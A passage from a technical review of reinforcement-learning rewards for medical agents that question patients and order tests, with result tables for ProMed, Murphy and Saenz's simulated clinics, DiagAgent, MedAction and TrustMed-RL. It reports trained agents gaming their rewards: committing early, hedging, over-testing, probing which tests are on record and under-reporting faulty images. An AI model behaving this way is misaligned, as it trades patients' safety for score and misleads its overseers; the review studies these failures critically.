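| Qwen3-1.7B | MedQA | 36.3 | 37.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | CMB | 19.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MedQA | 27.5 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CMB | 43.1 | 44.8 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedQA | 48.3 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CMB | 44.1 | 51.4 | 59.3 |

Ding and colleagues report an average relative gain of 54% over answering immediately, but about half of that comes from the smallest model on CMB. Compared with the correctness reward, which is a more informative baseline, the information reward added 1.0 to 2.3 points on MedQA, where each score has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. Two of the three gains on CMB are much larger. The information reward added about four hours to a training run of less than nine hours.

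They also removed parts of the method from the 8B model trained on MedQA, then tested each version on both datasets.

| Version | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with a prompt to ask questions | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| No first stage | 35.6 | 43.8 |
| No second stage | 53.3 | 41.4 |
| No information reward | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| No Shapley weighting | 54.6 | 42.7 |
| No division of reward between messages | 54.6 | 45.0 |
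| Full method | 55.6 | 45.5 |

The first stage matters most on MedQA, where reinforcement learning without it made the agent less accurate than the untrained model. Shapley weighting added only about 1 point on MedQA, within the margin of error, and 2.8 points on the unfamiliar CMB cases. The information reward as a whole added 4.7 points on CMB, but the full method scored only 1 point above the untrained model, so the reward mostly offset a loss that training would have caused without it.

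The improvement was larger in a test on 1,000 MIMIC-IV hospital records. The agent saw part of each record and could ask for more before predicting whether the patient would return to hospital. Accuracy was 41.6% for the original 8B model, 50.4% after training for correctness and 76.2% with *ProMed*. In one case, the agent asked about support at home and learned that the patient was leaving for hospice care, which made another admission unlikely. However, the original model scored below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no at random, so some of the gain may come from a change in its default answer.

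### Whether informative questions are useful

The weaker question in the first section yielded some information but had no value, because its answer could not change the decision. An information bonus can reward such questions heavily. Suppose an otherwise healthy patient has a cold, caused with equal probability by a rhinovirus or a seasonal coronavirus. A perfect test would yield 0.693 nats of information, almost seven times as much as the emergency question, but the advice would be to rest either way. At a weight of 0.2, the bonus for the test would still be 0.139, more than four times Murphy and Saenz's penalty for a question.

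Entropy also ignores how serious a mistake would be. After a first "no" in the emergency example, a second question is expected to reduce entropy by only 0.015 nats, which earns a bonus of 0.003 at the same weight. Yet that question starts the plan from the first section, which is worth 0.051 points and can catch emergencies that would otherwise bring a reward of −5. The bonus does encourage the question, but it is far smaller than the bonus for identifying the cold virus.

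Designers can reduce this problem by choosing which uncertainty the agent is rewarded for reducing. In two of Murphy and Saenz's three tasks, the hidden condition is the severity of the illness, which determines how good each action is, so distinctions between diseases that need the same treatment do not affect the calculation. *ProMed* similarly ties the value of a fact to the answer to the exam question, though its weights assign much of the reward to facts that do not help.

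The probabilities may also be wrong. Suppose a model estimates that only 1% of well patients have the sign in the emergency example, when the true figure is 20%. After one "yes", it would put the probability of an emergency at 91% instead of 33%. The entropy of its estimates would fall by 0.02 nats when it should have risen by 0.31, so the bonus would reward false confidence. Using the log-probability of the correct diagnosis helps, because confidence in a wrong diagnosis then lowers the reward, but the estimates still come from a model that may have learned the wrong associations.

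Ding and colleagues' comparisons include Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that requires no training and chooses the question with the highest expected reduction in entropy, as estimated by the model. With the 8B model on MedQA, it scored 36.7%, lower than both a prompt that simply encouraged questions (40.1%) and answering immediately (48.3%). But with the smallest model on CMB, it raised accuracy from 19.3% to 43.8%. Choosing questions by estimated information gain can therefore raise accuracy substantially or lower it, depending on the model and the cases.

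Verma and colleagues acknowledge that IGFT optimises each turn separately, without planning ahead. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to question users on general topics, addresses this by adding an estimate of the value of the rest of the conversation. It also caps the immediate reward so that one very productive question does not dominate training.

An agent trained to seek information may ask for more when it already has enough. Ding and colleagues tested their CMB-trained 8B model on Abg-CoQA, a set of general questions, some of them ambiguous. The model asked for clarification on 79.5% of the ambiguous questions, up from 60.2% before training. Its accuracy on the clear questions, which it should have answered directly, fell from 48.1% to 34.3%. Training for correctness alone lowered that accuracy further, to 30.9%, so the information reward was probably not the main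 cause.

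## A controlled comparison of outcome and information rewards

In free conversation, it is hard to tell whether an information bonus has made an agent ask better questions or just talk more. Murphy and Saenz tested the bonus in three small simulated clinics, where they could compare the agent with the best possible questioner. They trained the same model there with different rewards, then scored every version by the outcome reward alone.

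### Three simulated clinics

| Task | What the agent decides | Findings it can ask about | Possible decisions | Hidden condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refills | Whether to renew a blood pressure drug or painkiller | 12 | 5 | Severity: none, moderate or high |
| Diagnosis | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal symptoms | 18 | 5 | Severity: none, moderate or high |
| Dosing | How strongly to thin the patient's blood | 6 | 3 | Risks of clotting and bleeding, in nine combinations |

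At each turn, the agent either names one finding to check or commits to a decision. A simple program looks up the finding in the case and reports whether it is present. Each question lowers the reward by 0.03, and the agent has at most 10 turns, or 12 in the diagnosis task.

Murphy and Saenz set the probability of every finding and the score of every decision, so they could compute the exact best policy. It chooses each question by considering how each possible answer would change the best decision, and it stops when no remaining question is worth the penalty for asking it. In one test case, an adult with chest pain has an emergency. The best policy asks about troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), the electrocardiogram, breathlessness and low blood pressure. All four answers point to an emergency, so it starts emergency treatment. The total reward is 0.83, which implies that the treatment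 scores 0.95 before the penalties for the four questions.

The agent was MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google that is small by current standards. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* gives it 64.4% on MedQA, compared with 87.7% for the 27B text-only version. Each reinforcement learning run used GRPO for 60 steps, with groups of eight attempts and a pool of 300 generated cases. The main tests used 60 new cases, with 12 attempts at each.

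Murphy and Saenz assumed the scores for each decision, and no clinical experts have validated them. Each finding is either present or absent, and the simulated patients never misremember. The results therefore concern how rewards change an agent's questioning and do not measure the benefit or harm to real patients.

### Two tests before training

Murphy and Saenz recommend two inexpensive tests before anyone starts reinforcement learning. The *headroom test* measures how much questions can help. It compares the best policy's expected score, V*, with the expected score of the best single decision made without asking anything:

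gap = V* − maxₐ E[U[μ][a]].

In the emergency example from the first section, with three signs to ask about and a penalty of 0.03 per question, the best policy averages about 0.88 and sending everyone to hospital averages 0.64, a gap of 0.24. The gap is 0.161 for the diagnosis task and only 0.075 for dosing. Asking questions changes the best dose in 85% of cases, so for the dosing gap to be this small, the new dose must often be only slightly better than the original.

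The *support test* checks whether the model already behaves well sometimes. A case is supported if at least one of 12 attempts scores within 0.03 of the best policy. Untrained MedGemma had support on 35% of diagnosis cases and 52% of dosing cases. If support for the desired behaviour is zero, Murphy and Saenz advise adding supervised examples before reinforcement learning.

Research on other tasks partly supports this advice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that standard reinforcement learning often makes a model succeed more frequently without widening the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. But *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that multi-turn training can extend a model's abilities, mainly by improving long-term execution and recovery from errors.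 This advantage may shrink or reverse when the number of interactions is tightly limited, as in these clinics.

Support is also a lenient measure. An agent that succeeds in only one attempt in five has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. An agent can therefore have high support but usually perform poorly, as happened several times in this study.

### What the outcome reward taught

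The diagnosis task passed both tests. The table shows the results after training, with separate results for the 35 moderate and two high-risk cases. The "before charges" column adds 0.03 per question back to the average score, as a rough measure of how good the final decisions were.

| Training | Average score | Before charges | Questions | Moderate support | High-risk score | High-risk support |
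|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.326 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.340 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.098 | 0.33 |
| Outcome reward and information bonus | 0.313 | 0.375 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.157 | 0.50 |
| Separate phases, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.461 | 4.4 | 0.63 | 0.248 | 1.00 |
| Separate phases, step 60 | 0.304 | 0.454 | 5.0 | 0.74 | 0.158 | 0.50 |

The rows for the outcome reward and the information bonus average three training runs. The others come from single runs.

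Outcome-only training raised the average score by 0.034, but about 60% of that gain came from asking fewer questions. The agent asked 1.8 questions on average, while the best policy asks about 3.9. With the chest pain patient, its most common behaviour was to ask one question and then admit the patient to hospital, a middle option that scored 0.17. This was premature commitment, because three more questions would have lowered the score by 0.09 but could have led to a decision worth 0.95 instead of 0.20.

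Mistakes like this barely affect the average because emergencies are rare. Losing 0.66 on each of the two high-risk cases would lower the average over 60 cases by 0.022, which is less than asking every patient one more question would lower it.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the best policy for this same reward still asks 3.9 questions, so an agent that learned the task perfectly would ask more. Asking a question probably raises the agent's total reward only if the agent knows how to use the answer. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot cook has no incentive to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them. Similarly, an agent that can't yet combine four findings loses reward by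 collecting them, so it learns to stop collecting them and then gets no practice in combining them.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this problem in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. They trained a 7B model on MediQ, a benchmark in which the agent questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The outcome reward rose, but the number of new facts obtained per question did not. When they gave the same conversations to a stronger model to interpret, informative questions correlated more strongly with success.

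They also replaced every patient answer with "Unknown". This lowered the untrained model's score by 10.75 points, from 41.25 to 30.5, but the trained model's by only 5.5, from 61 to 55.5. Training had made the agent better at answering from the opening information and less dependent on the patient's answers.

### Adding the information bonus

Murphy and Saenz next added the entropy bonus from the previous section, with a weight of 0.2. The average score rose to 0.313, and about four fifths of the gain over the untrained model came from better decisions. Support on moderate cases rose to 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the outcome reward alone.

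The strongest evidence for the bonus is the improvement on moderate cases, which is about 2.4 times its standard error across training runs, although three runs per method is very few. The difference in average score, 0.028, is only 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The high-risk results are much weaker evidence because they come from only two patients. The untrained model had support on one of them. Two of the three outcome-only runs kept that support, for an average of 0.33 (standard deviation 0.29), and all three runs with the bonus kept it. But the agents trained with the bonus asked high-risk patients only 1.1 to 1.5 questions on average, so the bonus did not teach them to investigate emergencies properly.

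The study's title refers to "dense rewards", but GRPO received only the total bonus for each conversation. The experiment therefore suggests that rewarding an agent for finishing with less uncertainty helps, but it doesn't test whether crediting particular questions does. It also lacks a run with a smaller penalty per question and no bonus, which would show whether the information mattered or whether the agent only needed a smaller penalty.

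Zou and colleagues did credit individual questions. Their method raises the advantage of questions that bring out new evidence and lowers the advantage of those that don't, so that the changes cancel out within a conversation. On MediQ, a Qwen model scored 57.25 with this method, compared with 50.5 with outcome-only PPO training, and a Llama model scored 71.75, compared with 63.5. These results are better evidence for crediting individual questions than those from the three clinics.

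### Separating gathering from deciding

With either reward, a single score trains the agent both to ask questions and to decide. Murphy and Saenz also tried a version with separate phases, based loosely on DREAM, the method that Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed for the chicken-and-egg problem. In the gathering phase, the agent may only ask questions, and it is rewarded for getting answers from which the patient's hidden condition can be recovered. In the deciding phase, it sees only those answers, and its reward is the score of its decision. One model learns both phases, and a marker in its input indicates the current phase.

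The agent's decisions improved substantially, scoring 0.461 before charges at step 40, compared with 0.340 for the outcome reward. The agent had support on both high-risk patients, including the one that the other versions never handled well. However, Murphy and Saenz chose this checkpoint because it did best on the test cases, so it looks better than it would on new ones. By step 60, support had fallen back to one of the two patients.

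The agent also asked too many questions, averaging 4.4 at step 40 and 5.0 at step 60. It kept investigating patients who were well, and support on these benign cases fell from 0.48 to 0.04. As Murphy and Saenz describe them, neither phase directly teaches the agent when another question is no longer worth asking. DREAM did not need to teach this because its exploration phase has a fixed length and only the rewards earned afterwards count.

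Whether the step-60 agent is better depends heavily on the charge per question. At 0.03, it scores slightly below the agent trained with the information bonus. If the charge were below about 0.027 and neither agent's behavior changed, the step-60 agent would score higher. Since the charge is an assumption, the experiment can't show which agent would be better in a clinic.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* also treats gathering information and acting on it as distinct skills, but it starts training with the outcome reward and adds the information reward later, because its model rarely made specific guesses at first. The 7B model's success rate at Twenty Questions more than doubled.

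### How large the bonus should be

In the dosing task, Murphy and Saenz varied the weight of the bonus, λ. A useful question there reduces entropy by about 0.33 nats, so the bonus covers the charge when

λ × 0.33 ≥ 0.03, or λ ≥ 0.03 / 0.33 ≈ 0.09.

They tested weights on both sides of this threshold, with one training run for each. "High-clot" refers to the six test patients with a high risk of clotting.

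| Weight | Average score | Before charges | Questions | Stopped after one question | High-clot score | High-clot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.022 | 0.061 | 2.76 | 74% | 0.396 | 0.67 |
| 0 | −0.012 | 0.030 | 1.40 | 91% | 0.627 | 1.00 |
| 0.03 | −0.010 | 0.027 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.825 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.036 | 0.044 | 2.67 | 62% | 0.556 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.091 | 0.032 | 4.10 | 31% | 0.446 | 0.67 |

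The threshold predicted the number of questions well. At 0.03, a useful question still lowers the agent's reward by about 0.02 after the bonus, and the agent asked very few questions. At 0.2, such a question adds a net reward of 0.036 even if it does not improve the decision, and the agent asked too many. At 0.1, the bonus and the penalty for asking nearly cancel, and the agent averaged 2.67 questions, close to the best policy's 2.77.

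This setting did not raise the average score, which was lower than before training. Murphy and Saenz attribute this to the small headroom of 0.075. Another reason may be that the agent did not learn when to stop, which the average number of questions obscures. If 62% of consultations ended after one question, the remaining 38% must have averaged about 5.4 questions, in a task with only six findings. The agent seems to have mixed consultations that were too short with nearly exhaustive ones.

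Before question charges were subtracted, none of the trained versions scored higher on average than the untrained model. With no bonus, the agent's question charges fell by 0.041 and it lost about 0.031 through worse decisions, so its average score still rose by 0.010. These differences are small and could be noise, but they don't suggest that training improved the choice of dose.

At the threshold of 0.09, the bonus for an average useful question offsets the penalty for asking it. The threshold does not determine whether a question is worth asking, because the best policy asks questions even at the full penalty. The bonus is better understood as a correction for an agent that learns to ask too few questions, and the right size may vary by model and task.

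### Auditing the conversations

Choosing the weight by the high-clot score would have led to 0.03, where the agent asked the fewest questions. Murphy and Saenz found that the agent trained without a bonus did well on high-clot patients by choosing aggressive treatment with little information, and the agent trained at 0.03 probably did the same. Reporting dangerous cases separately is therefore not enough, because an agent can score better on them by treating everyone as high-risk.

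They also audited the conversations for seven problems:

| Problem | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Blind commitment | Decides without asking for any relevant finding |
| One-question collapse | Repeatedly decides after one question when the case needs more |
| Premature commitment | Decides before obtaining the findings that support the decision |
| Unsupported escalation | Chooses an urgent action without the evidence for it |
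| Hedging | Overuses a middle option that does acceptably in common cases |
| Over-gathering | Asks far more than the best policy, especially when patients are well |
| High-risk regression | Gets worse on high-risk patients while the average improves |

The problems overlap. The agent that admitted the chest pain patient after one question committed prematurely and also chose a middle option.

An agent can raise its average score and still fail the audit. Murphy and Saenz call this an exploit, which is debatable because the score they audit against is also the objective they chose. If the table of scores covered everything they want from a consultation, a shorter consultation with a higher average score would simply be more efficient. The label makes sense if a doctor also needs adequate evidence before acting, because the outcome reward does not require that and is then only a proxy for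 what they want.

### Training a model that already asks carefully

In the refill task, the untrained model never came close to the best policy on any of the seven high-risk test cases. After supervised fine-tuning on 800 example consultations, it came close at least sometimes on all seven. Murphy and Saenz then applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model.

| Training | Average score | Questions | High-risk score | High-risk support |
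|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 2.2 | 0.151 | 0.00 |
| Supervised warm start | 0.318 | 2.8 | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| Then outcome reward | 0.431 | 1.3 | 0.032 | 1.00 |
| Then information bonus | 0.415 | 1.6 | 0.043 | 1.00 |

Reinforcement learning cut the number of questions roughly in half and raised the average score well above the untrained model's. But the score on high-risk patients fell below the untrained model's. The typical attempt on these patients became much worse, but support remained at 1.00 because at least one of 12 attempts on each patient still succeeded.

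Asking fewer questions, which Murphy and Saenz give as the reason for the higher average, explains only part of the increase. Outcome-only training raised the average by 0.113 over the warm start, and only 0.045 of that came from lower question penalties. The agent must therefore also have made better decisions for many lower-risk patients. Worse results for high-risk patients lowered the average by only 0.019, so the new behaviour scored higher overall under the outcome reward, even though it harmed the patients who most needed careful questioning.

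The information bonus delayed this decline but did not prevent it. At an early checkpoint, the agent with the bonus scored 0.205 on high-risk patients, while the outcome-only agent had already dropped to −0.007. By the end of training, the two agents differed little. Each result comes from one run, but the early difference suggests that someone monitoring the high-risk score could have stopped training in time.

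### Trying to repair a biased warm start

In the last experiment, Murphy and Saenz tested whether reinforcement learning can restore a behaviour that is rare in the supervised examples. They returned to the diagnosis task and removed high-risk cases from the examples. When they removed every high-risk case, the fine-tuned model never chose emergency treatment, so it failed the support test.

When the researchers kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled attempts and passed the test. They tried to repair this version with the information bonus and with separate phases, then evaluated it on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk.

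| Training | Average score | Questions | High-risk score | High-risk support | Benign support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased warm start | 0.337 | 3.0 | −0.285 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Then information bonus | 0.236 | 2.2 | 0.092 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Then separate phases | 0.292 | 4.3 | 0.040 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The biased model's average score of 0.337 was higher than the untrained model's in the earlier diagnosis test, and it did not reveal the problem with emergencies. For every high-risk patient, at least one of the model's 12 attempts succeeded, but the typical attempt went badly.

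Both methods raised the high-risk score, but neither made the agent follow the correct procedure reliably. With the bonus, the agent asked high-risk patients only 1.4 questions on average and had support on just two of the 14. It had probably learned to hedge by admitting patients. If admitting an emergency patient scores 0.20, as in the chest pain case, doing so after 1.4 questions would score about 0.16, not far from the agent's 0.092. With separate phases, the agent questioned everyone at length and performed much worse on patients who were well.

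The shortage of high-risk patients during training may partly explain the failure. Judging by the batch settings, a run of 60 steps used about 240 cases. If 7% were high-risk, as in the test set, the agent trained on only about 17 high-risk cases. Murphy and Saenz suggest adding targeted supervised examples, sampling high-risk cases more often or giving that group its own reward, but have not yet tested these remedies. They are extending the study to the 27B model with more high-risk cases, and clinicians will review conversations without knowing how each agent was trained.

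## Learning which tests to order

Diagnosis usually requires tests as well as questions, and tests cost far more. In the hospital price list in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, prices range from $50 for a urinalysis to $4,866 for an MRI, with a CT scan at $1,306. Tests can also take hours or days, and some can harm the patient. For example, a biopsy can cause bleeding.

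A simulated patient can answer most questions from the case record, but a hospital record contains a test result only if a doctor ordered the test, usually because the doctor suspected something. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (2026) treats a missing result as a clue about the patient. An agent in training will often order tests that nobody performed. Some designers then generate a plausible result, while others tell the agent that the test is unavailable.

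### Generating the missing results

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained a model called DiagGym to produce a result for any test. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and used 114,239 patient records from MIMIC-IV, averaging 29 tests per patient. The model takes the patient's history, final diagnosis, earlier test results and the name of the requested test, and learns to reproduce the recorded result. Including the diagnosis helps keep the results consistent with the disease. For example, if the patient has appendicitis, an abdominal CT should show an inflamed appendix.

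They tested the model on 863 other patients, each with a different disease, and three physicians rated a sample of 100. The table compares the model with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model prompted to do the same task.

| Check | DiagGym | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the real result, rated by GPT-4o (0 to 5) | 3.57 | 2.58 |
| Similarity to the real result, rated by physicians (0 to 5) | 4.49 | 4.09 |
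| Patients whose results were consistent, according to GPT-4o (%) | 96.9 | 88.8 |
| Patients whose results were consistent, according to most physicians (%) | 95 | 54 |
| Distance from the real distribution of numerical results (lower is better) | 0.128 | 1.336 |

DiagGym also takes about half a second per result on one graphics processor, which matters when training requires many thousands of simulated tests.

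All these comparisons use tests that a doctor ordered, because no other real results exist. The model was built to generate results for tests that nobody ordered, but its accuracy on those has not been measured and is probably lower. Doctors tend to order an abdominal CT when they expect to find something, so the model may generate too many abnormal scans for patients who had no reason to be scanned. Having the diagnosis in the input could make this worse. In the pathology system of Hua and colleagues, a simulator that worked from the correct diagnosis reported a virus that the agent had never asked about.

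### What DiagAgent learned to order

Qiu and colleagues then trained an agent, DiagAgent, inside DiagGym. It starts with the patient's symptoms and history, and at each turn it either orders a test or gives a diagnosis. After a warm start on 1,000 cases, it trains with GRPO on this reward:

R = r_diag + 0.5 r_exam + r_turn

The first term is 1 if a judge model accepts the diagnosis and 0 otherwise. The last is 0.1 if the agent finishes within 12 turns. The middle term compares the agent's tests with a reference list:

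r_exam = 2 × (tests on both lists) / (tests ordered + tests on the reference list).

DeepSeek-V3 made the reference list from the tests the patient actually had, keeping those most informative about the final diagnosis and leaving out non-essential routine ones. If the agent orders four tests and three of them are on a reference list of five, r_exam is 6/9, or 0.67. If the agent also makes the correct diagnosis in time, the total reward is 1 + 0.33 + 0.1 = 1.43.

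The reward does not include the price of tests. Ordering one more test raises the expected r_exam whenever the chance that the test is on the list exceeds half the current r_exam. In this example, that threshold is one in three. An MRI with a 40% chance of being on the list would therefore raise the expected reward from this term, whatever its price and even if its result could not change the diagnosis.

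The table gives results for the 7B agent on 750 new MIMIC-IV patients, with DiagGym supplying the test results.

| Training | Average turns | Match with reference tests (%) | Correct diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 10.1 | 16.9 |
| Supervised, on all training cases | 8.0 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| Warm start only | 8.4 | 35.4 | 36.1 |
| Warm start, then diagnosis reward | 4.5 | 32.8 | 60.4 |
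| Warm start, then diagnosis and test rewards | 5.5 | 43.9 | 61.5 |

After the warm start, rewarding the diagnosis raised accuracy by 24 points and nearly halved the number of turns. Adding the test reward raised the match with the reference list by 11 points, but accuracy by only 1, well within the margin of error. The same addition raised accuracy by 4.4 points for a 14B model and 0.8 for a Llama model. The test reward therefore taught the agent to order what the doctors had ordered and added about one turn per patient, but it is unclear whether it improved the diagnoses.

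An agent that learns to copy doctors' test orders also learns to order their unnecessary tests. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* cites evidence that American doctors order significantly more laboratory tests and scans per visit than doctors in Britain or Germany, and MIMIC-IV comes from a single Boston hospital. Leaving routine tests off the reference list should help. But DeepSeek-V3 was shown the final diagnosis when it chose the list, so it may have left out tests that doctors reasonably ordered to rule out a dangerous alternative. The agent would then lose reward for ordering them. Qiu and colleagues did not measure how many of the agent's tests were unnecessary.

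The 14B agent diagnosed 62.7% of the MIMIC-IV patients correctly. On 1,507 cases from other sources, including published case reports and outpatient records, it reached 63.8%, compared with 60.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The tests it ordered had a 43.7% match with the reference tests on MIMIC-IV and a 33.6% match on the other cases, so its choice of tests seems to have transferred less well than its diagnoses. DiagGym generated the test results in both evaluations, so the outside cases gave the agent new patients but the same source of test results.

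In a separate evaluation, the agent received real results for the reference tests and only had to name the disease. It was right for 87.9% of the MIMIC-IV patients and 92.6% of the outside cases, where GPT-4o reached 87.1%. Its skill at interpreting results therefore does not depend on DiagGym. The drop from 87.9% to 62.7% when it had to choose its own tests resembles the gap between vignettes and conversations in the first section, though errors in the generated results could account for some of the drop.

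### What an "unavailable" reply gives away

The simplest alternative to generating results is to return only what is on record. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, first tried this when building the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A "gatekeeper" model holds the case file and reveals findings on request. In early trials, it replied "Not Available" to requests that the file did not cover. The researchers noticed that this reply revealed which requests differed from what the original doctors had done, and discouraged reasonable alternatives.

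Whether the records contain a test can be a strong clue to the diagnosis. Suppose appendicitis and gallbladder disease are equally likely, and the records contain an ultrasound for 80% of gallbladder patients but only 30% of appendicitis patients. Learning that there is no ultrasound lowers the probability of gallbladder disease from 50% to 22%, although nobody has examined the patient.

Nori and colleagues switched to generated results. Physicians then reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and generated. They flagged eight as possibly problematic and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. Their review is good evidence against leaks, but it can't show that the generated results were correct.

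LA-CDM, the agent in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, uses only recorded test results. Its data cover 2,400 patients with appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis or pancreatitis, and it can order 12 kinds of test. One language model plays two roles. The first gives the most likely disease and a confidence from 0 to 10. The second uses that hypothesis to either order a test or give a diagnosis. Training alternates between the two roles. The first role's reward is log c if the hypothesis is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong, where c is the confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Without the first role, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.5%.

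When LA-CDM orders a test that is not on record, it receives a message to choose something else. Only tests performed are charged for, so the request appears to carry no charge. The agent could therefore order an ultrasound just to find out whether the doctors had thought one worthwhile. *EvoClinician* charges for tests whose results are unavailable, and Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, subtract a penalty for each unavailable request. These measures discourage ordering tests just for this information, but the agent still learns something whenever it is told that a test is unavailable.

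*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds training environments from 2,896 published case reports. The prompt for its supervised model instructs it to treat unavailable tests as a reason to "PIVOT" to other diagnoses. The prompt for its reinforcement learning agent explains that "UNAVAILABLE" means the test is not part of the case's workup. In a hospital, a scan may be unavailable simply because the scanner is broken, so an agent trained this way might drop a correct suspicion. Apart from the observation by Nori and colleagues, there is little evidence on how large an effect "unavailable" replies have. Running the same agent on the same cases, once with these replies and once with generated results, would help to measure it.

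### Rewarding documented tests

The reinforcement learning version of MedAction trains Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO. The agent has at most eight turns, can order one test in each and must state its current best diagnosis every time. A correct final diagnosis earns 1 point. The agent can earn up to 0.4 more for its tests, according to

R_test = (documented tests ordered that did not worsen the diagnosis) / (all tests that were ordered, documented or both).

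A test counts as worsening the diagnosis if the agent's next stated diagnosis is further from the true one in PrimeKG, a network of diseases and their relationships. Suppose a case report documents five tests and the agent orders four, three of which are in the report. Six different tests were either documented or ordered, so R_test is 3/6, which the cap reduces to 0.4. If one of the three shared tests worsened the diagnosis, R_test is 2/6, or 0.33.

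The table gives the share of correct diagnoses on an existing benchmark, MedR-Bench, and on 300 rare-disease cases that Hsu and colleagues collected.

| Reward for tests | MedR-Bench (%) | Rare diseases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 64 |
| Overlap with documented tests | 75 | 73 |
| Overlap, excluding tests that worsened the diagnosis | 77 | 73 |

Rewarding documented tests helped more in MedAction than in DiagAgent, possibly because their environments differ. DiagGym, which DiagAgent uses, returns a result for every test. In MedAction, an undocumented test uses up one of eight turns and reveals nothing, so it helps the agent to guess what the case report contains. Guessing this would be much less useful in a hospital, where most tests return a result.

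Excluding tests that worsened the diagnosis made little difference to accuracy. It cut the share of tests followed by a worse diagnosis from 15.2% to 4.6%. But the share followed by a better diagnosis hardly changed, from 34.7% to 35.1%, so the share followed by no change must have risen from about 50% to 60%. The agent may have learned to stick to its stated diagnosis, which is an easy way to avoid losing reward. Even a careful doctor sometimes moves away from the correct diagnosis for a while because a test result is misleading.

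Hsu and colleagues also describe several failures during development. When they gave partial credit for tests that resembled documented ones, the agent ordered tests with similar names but different purposes. Partial credit for similar diagnoses led it to settle quickly on wrong diseases in the right organ system. It sometimes repeated a test under another name until they added a penalty. Without a small bonus for varied behaviour, it ordered the same common panels for every patient. They do not give figures for these failures.

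A clinician assessed unnecessary testing directly, but only for the supervised model. Without knowing which model had produced each workup, the clinician judged 18.4% of the supervised model's tests redundant, compared with 49.1% for the same model before training. One clinician's opinion is limited evidence, but it does not depend on what the original doctors ordered.

### Evidence coverage and mismatched images

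In *TrustMed-RL*, an 8B model that reads both text and images works through rare-disease cases with 42 possible tests. Its reward for a diagnosis is

d × (0.10 + 0.90√c),

where d is the credit for correctness and c is the share of the case's imaging and other picture-based records for which the agent has obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 without any reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1.00 with all of them. This discourages lucky guesses. It also means that an agent that already has the right answer after one report out of four can nearly double its reward by collecting the other three.

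Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 24.7% to 37.1%, and the agent obtained 73.2% of the available test findings, up from 57.1%. It also produced the clearest measured sign of over-testing in these systems. The average number of turns spent on tests, examinations and literature searches rose from 10.2 to 17.8, close to the limit of 20, but the number of actions that revealed anything new about the patient rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. Searches account for at most three of the extra turns, so much of the extra work was probably wasted.

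*TrustMed-RL* also tests whether the agent notices when a result does not match the test it ordered. In some episodes, the environment returns the wrong kind of image or an image of the wrong body part. The agent should report the mismatch and hand the case to a clinician. It receives 0.90 for identifying what is wrong and 0.65 for noticing a problem but describing it incorrectly. It loses 0.10 for a false alarm or for accepting a mismatched image and giving a diagnosis.

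| | Wrong kind of image caught (%) | Wrong body part caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 92.2 | 73.3 | 3.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 82.2 | 52.6 | 2.2 |

The agent became better at diagnosis but worse at noticing faulty evidence, even though the reward covered both. The paper suggests that training on images with several faults at once gave the agent too little practice in recognising each one. The agent may also have had less incentive to report a mismatch as its diagnoses improved, because reporting one meant giving up a diagnosis reward it was now more likely to earn. The fall in false alarms fits this explanation. The check used only swapped images, so it would not show whether the agent can spot a plausible but wrong blood result.

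### Putting a price on tests

An outcome reward with no charge gives the same score to a cheap workup and a wasteful one if both end in the right diagnosis, as Peng and colleagues point out. That does not always lead to more testing. LA-CDM became cheaper with training even without a charge:

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Test cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| LA-CDM before training | 64.5 | $1,522 |
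| LA-CDM trained without a charge | 82.3 | $1,428 |
| LA-CDM trained with a charge | 81.3 | $1,296 |
| Separate model given every recorded result | 92.8 | $3,793 |

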